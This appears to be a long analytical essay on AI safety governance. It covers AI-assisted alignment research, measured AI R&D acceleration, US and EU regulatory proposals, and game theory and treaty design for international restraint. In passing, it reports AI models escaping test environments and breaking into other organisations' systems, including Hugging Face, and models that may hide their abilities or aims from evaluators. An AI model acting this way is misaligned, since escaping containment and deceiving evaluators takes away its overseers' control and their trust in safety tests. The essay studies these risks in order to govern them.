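Google DeepMind tries to get around the circular dependence between safety research and more capable AI in small steps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, do not expect people alone to be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves, so they use AI to help. They train the model to have good aims, but they also monitor it and limit what it can access, as a company would with an employee it didn't trust, so they never have to trust the model completely. They expect AI to take on more of the safety tasks if AI progress accelerates sharply, though building an AI that does safety research is not the main aim of their approach.

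This depends on an assumption Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. Roughly, general capability does not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. If so, developers can test their methods on each new system and find mistaken assumptions while the stakes are still moderate. But they explicitly do not assume any limit on how fast these steps follow one another in calendar time, so their argument is still open to the reply above. Small steps give developers plenty of chances to notice problems, but if each step lasts a week, people may not have time to fix them. The obvious remedy is to have AI fix them, which again raises the question of whether that AI can be trusted.

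Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* focuses more on time than *Paths and waystations*, from the same 2025 series. It describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the other, safe access to better AI helps people improve safety, risk evaluation and restraint. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop will outpace the capability loop or hold it back. The best place for this is a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but not capable enough to overpower people despite the precautions.

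If the sweet spot exists, it breaks the circular dependency, because developers there need precautions that work against moderately capable systems, not a full solution to alignment. But it might be narrow, or AI might become good at capability research well before it becomes good at safety research. Carlsmith sees restraint as a way to spend longer in the sweet spot. On this view, automated alignment research is closer to a complement to restraint than a substitute for it, since a capable AI researcher is more useful the longer its developer can use it before moving on to more capable systems.

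### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently, these loops were mostly forecast rather than measured. In late 2026, two groups published measurements of AI's role in AI research. The first was the evaluation organisation METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing.

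METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on this index (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica notes, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

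METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half and argues that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up. A company has a strong reason to buy more computing power when its researchers become more productive.

Even a doubling in overall AI progress implies a much larger gain in individual researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that gain by working backwards from the doubling. AI capability comes from better software and from more computing power for training. AI assistance speeds up only the software, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Software improvements need both labour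 and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls this figure very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

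This arithmetic is better news for safety than the headline suggests. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

Suppose safety research follows the same equation, which nobody has shown, and that AI multiplies safety researchers' labour by ten while their computing power stays the same. Their progress speeds up by a factor of $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5, well above the doubling in capability. But if the company cuts their computing power to a quarter because capability teams can now use so much more, the factor drops to 1.9 and safety falls slightly behind. On these numbers, OpenAI's 20% commitment looks much more important.

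The tenfold figure is also relevant only if it applies to safety work. The benchmark index measures what models can do, so it is weak evidence of how quickly people are learning to make them safe. Lorica observes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which many safety questions lack.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked at a narrower skill, research taste. They define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. Each of their eight tasks gives the AI a research problem, and the AI decides which experiments to run. In every run, the same separate coding agent carries out the experiments on a single high-end graphics processor. The AI can use up to 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours overall.

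The human baseline for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 recruits with relevant research experience. The main measure is how much computing time the model and the human expert each need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

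Final scores tell a calmer story. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only how good each result was at the end, they found no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months across the whole period. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the best results are not improving at anything like the same rate. They also looked for submissions containing an element that did not exist in the literature, and found none among the 540 by models that they examined. (The human experts had none either.)

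Two other findings matter more for safety. The first is relevant because safety researchers very often have to work without a reliable score. TasteVal normally lets the researcher see scores on practice data, but for four tasks Jaffe and Sherburn removed these scores, so the model had to judge for itself how well it was doing. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts in the comparison still had the scores, so the true effect could be smaller.

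The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Mistaking luck for improvement wastes some time in capability research, but in safety research it could lead a developer to adopt a protection that never worked.

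### Is safety research keeping up?

One TasteVal topic is aligning models against adversarial prompts, but the main results pool all the tasks and give no separate figure for safety. The closest to a direct measurement is a study by Chen and colleagues from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known failure to reduce, such as deception, flattery or obeying prompts designed to get round safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and then tried to improve the scores without damaging the model's general abilities.

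Across ten such failures, the best automated methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the human researchers' ideas as starting points did not help. These results are good evidence that AI can already do some useful safety research. But they compare the quality of methods, not how much faster a safety team works with such agents, so they don't give a value for $g_S$.

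Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure and left out harder problems, such as supervising a system on work that people can't judge well. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls measurable problems "number-go-up" tasks, a phrase from Carlsmith, and argues that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are hard to turn into a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That question is the original reason for thinking safety research needs better models.

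AI is further behind at deciding what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which experienced researchers clearly preferred one. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness outside safety. They asked six models to write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of human research communities. That test counts a good idea as a failure if nobody published it, so it probably exaggerates the gap somewhat.

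Even if AI greatly speeds up part of safety research, the whole may become only moderately faster. Suppose a safety team spends 40% of its time on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and the other 60% on judgment that AI does not speed up. Work that took 100 days now takes 64, so the team is 1.56 times as fast. If capability progress has doubled in speed in the meantime, the team does about 78% as much safety work at each level of AI capability as it did before. To keep up, about 56% of its work would have to be the kind that AI speeds up tenfold. Capability teams also have work that can't be measured, but benchmark scores are a much better measure of what they want than deception scores are of whether a superintelligence would be safe.

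On this evidence, safety research is probably speeding up, but probably by less than capability research. The second judgment is based on which tasks AI does well rather than on a measured rate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to run a better test. Researchers randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them all eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If METR repeated the experiment with a safety task alongside the engineering one, it could compare $g_S$ with $g_C$ directly, at least for safety work that somebody knows how to score.

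## What must exist before rules on AI developers can work?

METR could measure how much a newer model helped because its participants worked on a task with an agreed score. Lawmakers who want to keep dangerous models off the market also need an agreed measure. A rule such as "no release before a safety evaluation" works only if people agree on which danger to evaluate and evaluators have a method for measuring it. The evaluators also need staff and access to the model. The rule needs a passing threshold and somebody with the power to block a model that fails.

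### What goes wrong when one piece is missing

Without an agreed definition of loss of control, the same event can be an emergency under one rule but not under another. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases of its models escaping from test environments into other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these cases were not loss of control if the company could still shut the models down. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, and that item does not mention injury. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, counts loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

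Evaluators need access to models as well as a method for testing them. In the United States, the main public evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test models before release, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But these agreements do not give CAISI the authority to hold a model back.

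The rule needs two thresholds. The first determines which developers it covers, and is fairly easy to write down. Anthropic proposes to cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The second determines how much danger is too much. Anthropic describes it only as "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model poses such a risk.

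In June 2026 the US government used its power to block AI models with little else in place to support the decision. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the risk was no different from that of other models on the market, and that one narrow workaround did not justify a recall. Both claims could be true, and without a published threshold nobody could say whether the model had failed. The government later reversed itself. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*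 (2026) describes the episode as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control".

Measurement and the power to block are complements, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a good test catches 8 of them but wrongly fails 9 of the 90 safe ones. If the results are only advice and developers follow half of it, the test keeps 4 dangerous models off the market. If the results are binding, it blocks 8 dangerous models but also blocks 9 safe ones. If a coin toss replaced the test, binding results would block, on average, 5 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, and a regulator who blocked that many safe products would probably soon lose that power.

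### OpenAI's blueprint, read as a sequence

A short list of duties can depend on a lot that it doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), which proposes federal rules in three parts, is an example. Congress would turn recent state laws into a national framework and then override the states on the same risks. It would make CAISI the country's main evaluator, with a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. Agencies would also strengthen defences against biological and cyber attacks.

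Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marked up the proposal clause by clause under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) argues that the proposal "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The table sorts the proposal's main items by what Khan says each one needs.

| Proposal | What already exists | What is still missing |
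|---|---|---|
| Public transparency reports | Company reports, California's SB 53, the EU Code of Practice | Required contents, and someone to rule on disputed redactions |
| Whistleblower protection | Long-standing US laws, plus SB 53 | A definition of "severe risk" |
| Tighter export controls on chips | An agency that already runs them | Nothing new |
| Incident reporting | Broad agreement that it should happen | A definition of a reportable incident |
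| Ban on federal use of unevaluated models | The government's control of its own purchases | A recognised evaluation |
| Annual independent audits | Little | Qualified auditors and common standards |
| Compulsory evaluation before release | CAISI's voluntary evaluations | Methods, expert staff, secure computers |
| Tracking of self-improvement and loss of control | No agreed measures | The measures themselves |

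Transparency reports are the easiest item for Congress to start with, but each company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to black out. To address this, Khan proposes that the company file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, who can check what the public version leaves out.

The last row is the biggest problem because so many other rows depend on it. OpenAI wants companies to evaluate and report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. It also says policymakers have no reliable way to measure this, and asks CAISI to develop one urgently. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a law that set its limit at a doubling of speed would apply to the company under one calculation and not under another.

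Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. "Dangerous model behavior", one of OpenAI's triggers for a report, seems at least as hard to define.

Calling the order "unstated" is a little unfair, because OpenAI does give some of it. OpenAI says that compulsory evaluations should begin "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity" and that CAISI should take on new duties gradually. OpenAI also says it expects others to refine the details. Khan's criticism still holds on one point, which is that OpenAI doesn't say how anyone would know that CAISI was ready. A new agency under political pressure to start could declare itself ready too early, and a company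 that disliked the rule could argue indefinitely that the agency wasn't ready.

### A deadline that releases the model

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes, but could not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

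Suppose CAISI can evaluate 12 models a year. If companies submit 24, half go on sale without an evaluation. Khan calls this an inversion of normal precaution, because the rule restricts companies least when the evaluator is busiest. By Khan's reading, the House draft of a Great American AI Act implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects a shortage of people more than of computing power, because running tests costs far less than training a model, while experts can earn much more in industry.

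Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension helps with a temporary rush but not a permanent shortage. If 24 models a year keep arriving and none can go on sale without an evaluation, the queue grows by a year's work every year. The shortage of evaluators then becomes a form of capability restraint, though nobody has decided that a slowdown is needed or how long it should last. Some advocates of restraint may welcome this, but companies would certainly press Congress to drop the rule.

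Testing fewer things is one way to reduce the need for staff. Only about five American companies build the most advanced models, so Khan doubts that the country needs the new industry of certified private assessors that OpenAI envisions. Government employees could do the work, perhaps sooner, and no company would be paying its own examiner. But new versions and internal uses of these models may multiply, so Khan also accepts a mixture of public and private assessors.

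Whoever designs the tests has a large say in what counts as dangerous, even if Congress writes an impartial law around them. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures together with the developers and to use data that the developers supply. Some reliance on developers is unavoidable, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan recommends published methods, independent checks and a final version written by the public agency.

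A release rule is also limited because companies use their best models internally before they sell them. If an AI system sabotages research or escapes from the company's computers at that stage, an evaluation just before release comes too late. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds periodic assessments that cover internal use. These assessments depend more than the others on assessors and measures that do not yet exist.

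### The gap between state and federal law

Congress can override state laws with one vote, but CAISI will need years to develop its measures. If Congress overrides the state laws first, the country could spend those years with neither state nor federal rules in force. Khan considers this the most serious hazard in the blueprint, since SB 53 is already in force and has its own definitions and penalties.

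State AI laws are under federal pressure. A December 2025 executive order aimed to protect AI companies from inconsistent state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would override local laws on AI development but leave laws on deployment in place, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75: Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The act would also require independent audits of the leading developers, which again raises the question of where the auditors would come from.

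OpenAI would have Congress override state law "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That could mean when the framework is enacted or when it is working, which might be years later. Anthropic sets a stricter condition. It would have Congress leave state law alone unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and even then it wants the override to be narrow. But a strong law would meet this condition even if the agency responsible for it had no staff. Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal oversight by letting state laws lapse only after CAISI has published its methods and completed a certain number of evaluations.

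### Anthropic's alternative: a government that can say no

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which government can block or reverse a release. Anthropic is more tentative. It says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers a set of options for doing so and acknowledges that lawmakers might begin with something lighter.

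Under its main option, an agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published its required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

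The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests possible limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or preventing it from acting on its own view of the risk.

Only the last violation requires anyone to measure danger. Without any advance in the science of loss of control, an official can check whether a report exists, who paid the evaluator and how many days of access the evaluator had. So a government could start using part of this blocking power before the measures of danger are ready, which OpenAI's design does not allow at any stage. But a developer could meet all the procedural requirements with a bad test. If the agency also can't use its own judgment, only the evaluator can prevent this.

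Anthropic therefore warns that developers may look for the least demanding evaluators, and suggests that government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also wants each developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage, though it concedes that a mature supply of evaluators does not exist. Six months is very little time to create one. Anthropic's fallback, which resembles Khan's, is a government evaluation team that could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators.

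Fines and lawsuits are another way to enforce rules, and courts can often act without a forecast of danger because the harm has already happened. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its models breaking into the company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California law about computer access and argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence. Such liability gives companies a reason to be careful now, but it works less well for the worst risks because, as Khan points out, a judgment does not undo a catastrophe.

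### What the White House and the EU have done without waiting

The US government and the EU have both acted before the science of measurement is finished. According to Chatham House, President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies that release their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit them, and feared losing customers to rivals that appeared to have government approval. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release the text, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*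 (2026). For anyone who cannot see the framework, secrecy creates much the same difficulty as a missing definition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it with Trump. Mascellino describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should keep them from hacking. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

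The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) observes that it names no auditors. None of the reported terms limits how fast the companies may develop AI, and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises the deal as telling them to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei called the Accord "a start", and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

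Still, auditors can already do part of what it asks for. They can check whether a company's monitoring was switched on, or whether anyone followed up an alarm, without a measure of how close a model is to escaping human control. But the companies already had several of these controls, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), and the model in the Hugging Face incident got past one that was meant to isolate it from the web. The outside audits could therefore be the most useful addition, if the auditors are competent and free to report bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but Khan raises the same concern about auditors who are hired and paid by the company they audit.

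Unlike the Accord, the EU's AI Act has legal force. The European Commission has been able to enforce it for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can test a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

In this case, the powers took effect before the interpretation of some of the duties was settled. Companies can follow a Code of Practice, which includes a commitment to assign four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. In late October, almost three months after the powers took effect, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still setting out how to interpret this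 commitment, with a checklist for companies. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, which have long experience of assigning responsibility but offer much less guidance on measuring loss of control.

### What researchers still have to supply

In *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical state of the art, and found measures that relied on more than the available tools could do.

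*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors come from 13 countries, gives a more recent list of what is missing. Even a regulator with a large staff and full blocking power would lack the items on it. For loss of control, evaluators need tests that still work when a model recognises them and hides its abilities or its aims. They also need ways to check oversight that companies have handed from people to other AI systems. This complicates OpenAI's suggestion that AI could help with the assessments, because evaluators would save staff time but have a second system to verify. For biological and chemical weapons, researchers need better studies of how much a model actually helps an attacker, and practical thresholds for how much help is unacceptable.

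By contrast, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature for sexual images of children and AI tools that undress people in photographs. They see the main obstacle as a lack of common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Lawmakers can require developers to filter such images from training data without waiting for a new theory of evaluation.

The contributors also think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless companies have incentives to use them. OpenAI may be an example. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that people inside the company warned about safety months before its models broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives dismissed the warnings. If the report is right, some people at the company saw the danger, but nobody with the power to act on their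 warnings did so.

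## What must exist before rival states can agree to slow down?

A legislature can give someone the power to act on a warning within one country, but no one has that power over both the United States and China. Unless one forces the other, each will slow down only if it expects to be better off doing so, which depends heavily on what it thinks the other will do.

### When holding back pays

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith gives an example in which the incentives are less bleak. Suppose a country believes that building superintelligence first carries a 50% risk of human extinction, and that it will lead the world order if humanity survives. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and the rival leads if humanity survives. If neither rushes,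 the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

If the rival will rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, because finishing first means a lower risk and a better outcome. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and leading the world may not be worth that increase.

Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but invented ones can illustrate how the choices compare. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by one's own country 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. Suppose that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value to the country making the choice.

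| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Both countries can end up rushing just because each expects the other to. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to do the same.

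The result depends on the assumed values. If the country thinks a rival-led world is worth less than about 0.11, it does better by rushing even when the rival holds back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The incentives can also favor holding back more strongly than in a stag hunt. Suppose that when both countries rush, both build superintelligence, either system can cause extinction, and the two fail independently. The chance of survival is then only 20%, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.15, and holding back is better whatever the rival does.

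The worst case for an agreement is a government that doesn't believe in the danger. If it puts the risk of extinction at 2% whatever anyone does, rushing alone is worth 0.98 to it, while mutual restraint and mutual rushing are each worth 0.735. It therefore gains nothing from a deal, and it loses something if the deal delays the benefits of AI. Carlsmith likewise argues, without the numbers, that such a government would race regardless of what others did and might not even want a world in which everyone slowed down. A rival that does believe in the danger then has little reason to hold back alone.

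Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because a lead in AI may not let a country dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In their revised table, though, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall a little further to produce a stag hunt. Their point that racing makes rivals more likely to race doesn't depend on the table.

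### What an agreement would have to rest on

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at MIRI, contains a full draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic's proposal for domestic oversight in the United States starts at 10²⁵.

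The table lists what such an agreement needs. The technical entries describe the position in late 2025, mostly according to Scher and colleagues.

| Requirement | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the chips are | Partly exists | Large sites are easy to find, but there is no complete register |
| Monitoring what the chips do | Under development | Inspectors could do it on site; tamper-resistant devices are not ready |
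| Detecting secret data centres | Partly exists | Satellites, electricity records, informants |
| Detecting secret research | Mostly missing | Interviews and whistleblowers, with no physical trace to check |
| Agreed thresholds | Missing | Researchers have proposed numbers, but states have not accepted any |
| A response to violations | Missing | States have sanctions and weapons, but no common rule for using them |
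| A trusted body to approve new systems | Missing | Rivals fear that it would leak their secrets |
| Political will | Missing | Discussed below |

Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a site with 10,000 or more H100s (a leading Nvidia chip) gives off enough heat and draws enough power for satellites to spot it. Smaller clusters are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues set deadlines for authorities to register them, which roughly match the time a cluster would need to reach the banned amount of training. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, so authorities have 10 days to register it. A cluster of 100 would take 117 days and has a deadline of 100 days, and for 16 chips both periods are about two years. Anyone with more than 16 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The schedule is weakest for the largest clusters, because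 100,000 chips could reach the limit in under three hours but their deadline is the end of the first day.

Sales records would also not show where smuggled chips ended up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips.

Inspectors who find a chip also need to determine whether it is running an existing model or training a new one. Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and devices built into the chips might later replace some of their visits. Chips in use in 2025 had no suitable tracking software, owners could refuse to install it, and a determined state could probably defeat it.

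Secret research is the hardest part to verify. On past trends, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips after two years, and below one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some AI research as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for states to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Carlsmith is more doubtful and points to the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after a treaty had banned such weapons. Surveillance strict enough to rule out secret AI research would also be frightening. Even so, Carlsmith thinks that by controlling only chips, a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building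 a potentially world-ending system.

An agreement also has to deal with open violations. The draft by Scher and colleagues begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows sabotage or narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A country determined to race might refuse. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

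Whether states need a trusted body to approve new systems depends on what their agreement is for. Carlsmith wants restraint to allow further development once it is safe enough. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a neutral regulator. An international regulator would probably employ people from rival states, and a safety case can contain methods that a rival wants to steal. States could avoid this problem by stopping all development, but then they would have no agreed way to start again.

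### Building the off switch first

MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), tries to separate the ability to stop from the decision to stop. An "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments halt dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build it without committing to use it, and a government that doubts the risk of losing control of AI might still want it as a defence against terrorists or a rogue state's AI project.

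The agenda divides a halt into three phases, each needing different preparation. The emergency phase might involve shutting down an AI system that has escaped from its developer, and governments would need response plans and redundant ways to switch off a data centre. The second phase, a short pause of months to years, would allow time for negotiation and could begin in the United States alone if American companies were far enough ahead. The last phase is a moratorium that could continue for decades, and governments would need lasting control over chips to maintain it.

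In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about others, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So a domestic pause might allow time to negotiate an agreement, but not to invent the means of verifying it.

Many questions about the off switch for AI development are still open. MIRI's researchers ask whether a US president who wanted to halt development tomorrow would have the legal power to do so, which parts of the switch must be in place well in advance, and how far powerful models could spread before a halt became impossible. They also ask who should decide when to use the switch, since acting on a false alarm would do harm and acting too late could be useless.

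Separating the capacity from the decision makes the proposal easier to support, but doesn't remove the need for agreement. The United States can write its own emergency plans and register its own chips, but it can't put inspectors in Chinese data centres without China's consent. China may also suspect that an off switch designed in Washington would stop only Chinese projects.

### Six stages, and how they depend on one another

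Scher and colleagues sketch a path from the present to their full agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation and base it partly on how earlier arms control agreements developed.

1. **Declarations and preparation.** The two leaders rule out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Their governments start tracking chips and researching verification.
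2. **Communication and disclosure.** Officials set up secure channels. Each country confidentially tells the other where its data centres are and gives notice of very large training runs.
3. **Negotiation and trials.** The countries negotiate limits on training and test ways to check how the other side uses its chips.
4. **The agreement takes effect.** States register and monitor chips, and enforce the limits on training and research.
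5. **Using the time.** Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. **Building superintelligence safely.**

Some of these links are much stronger than others. A binding limit in stage 4 can't work between distrustful states unless they can check it, so the trials in stage 3 must come first. Disclosing data centre locations in stage 2 makes those trials easier, because each side can compare the list with its own intelligence. But officials can open a hotline without first issuing a declaration, and either country can fund verification research without the other's help. Several steps in the first two stages could therefore happen in any order.

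The largest gap is between stages 2 and 3. A government can share a list of data centres while still planning to win the race. To negotiate a ban on its own most advanced training runs, it has to give up that plan, and the earlier stages don't guarantee that it will. Regular contact may build trust, but a government needs much more trust to believe that its rival will stop these runs than to believe that it will report an accident.

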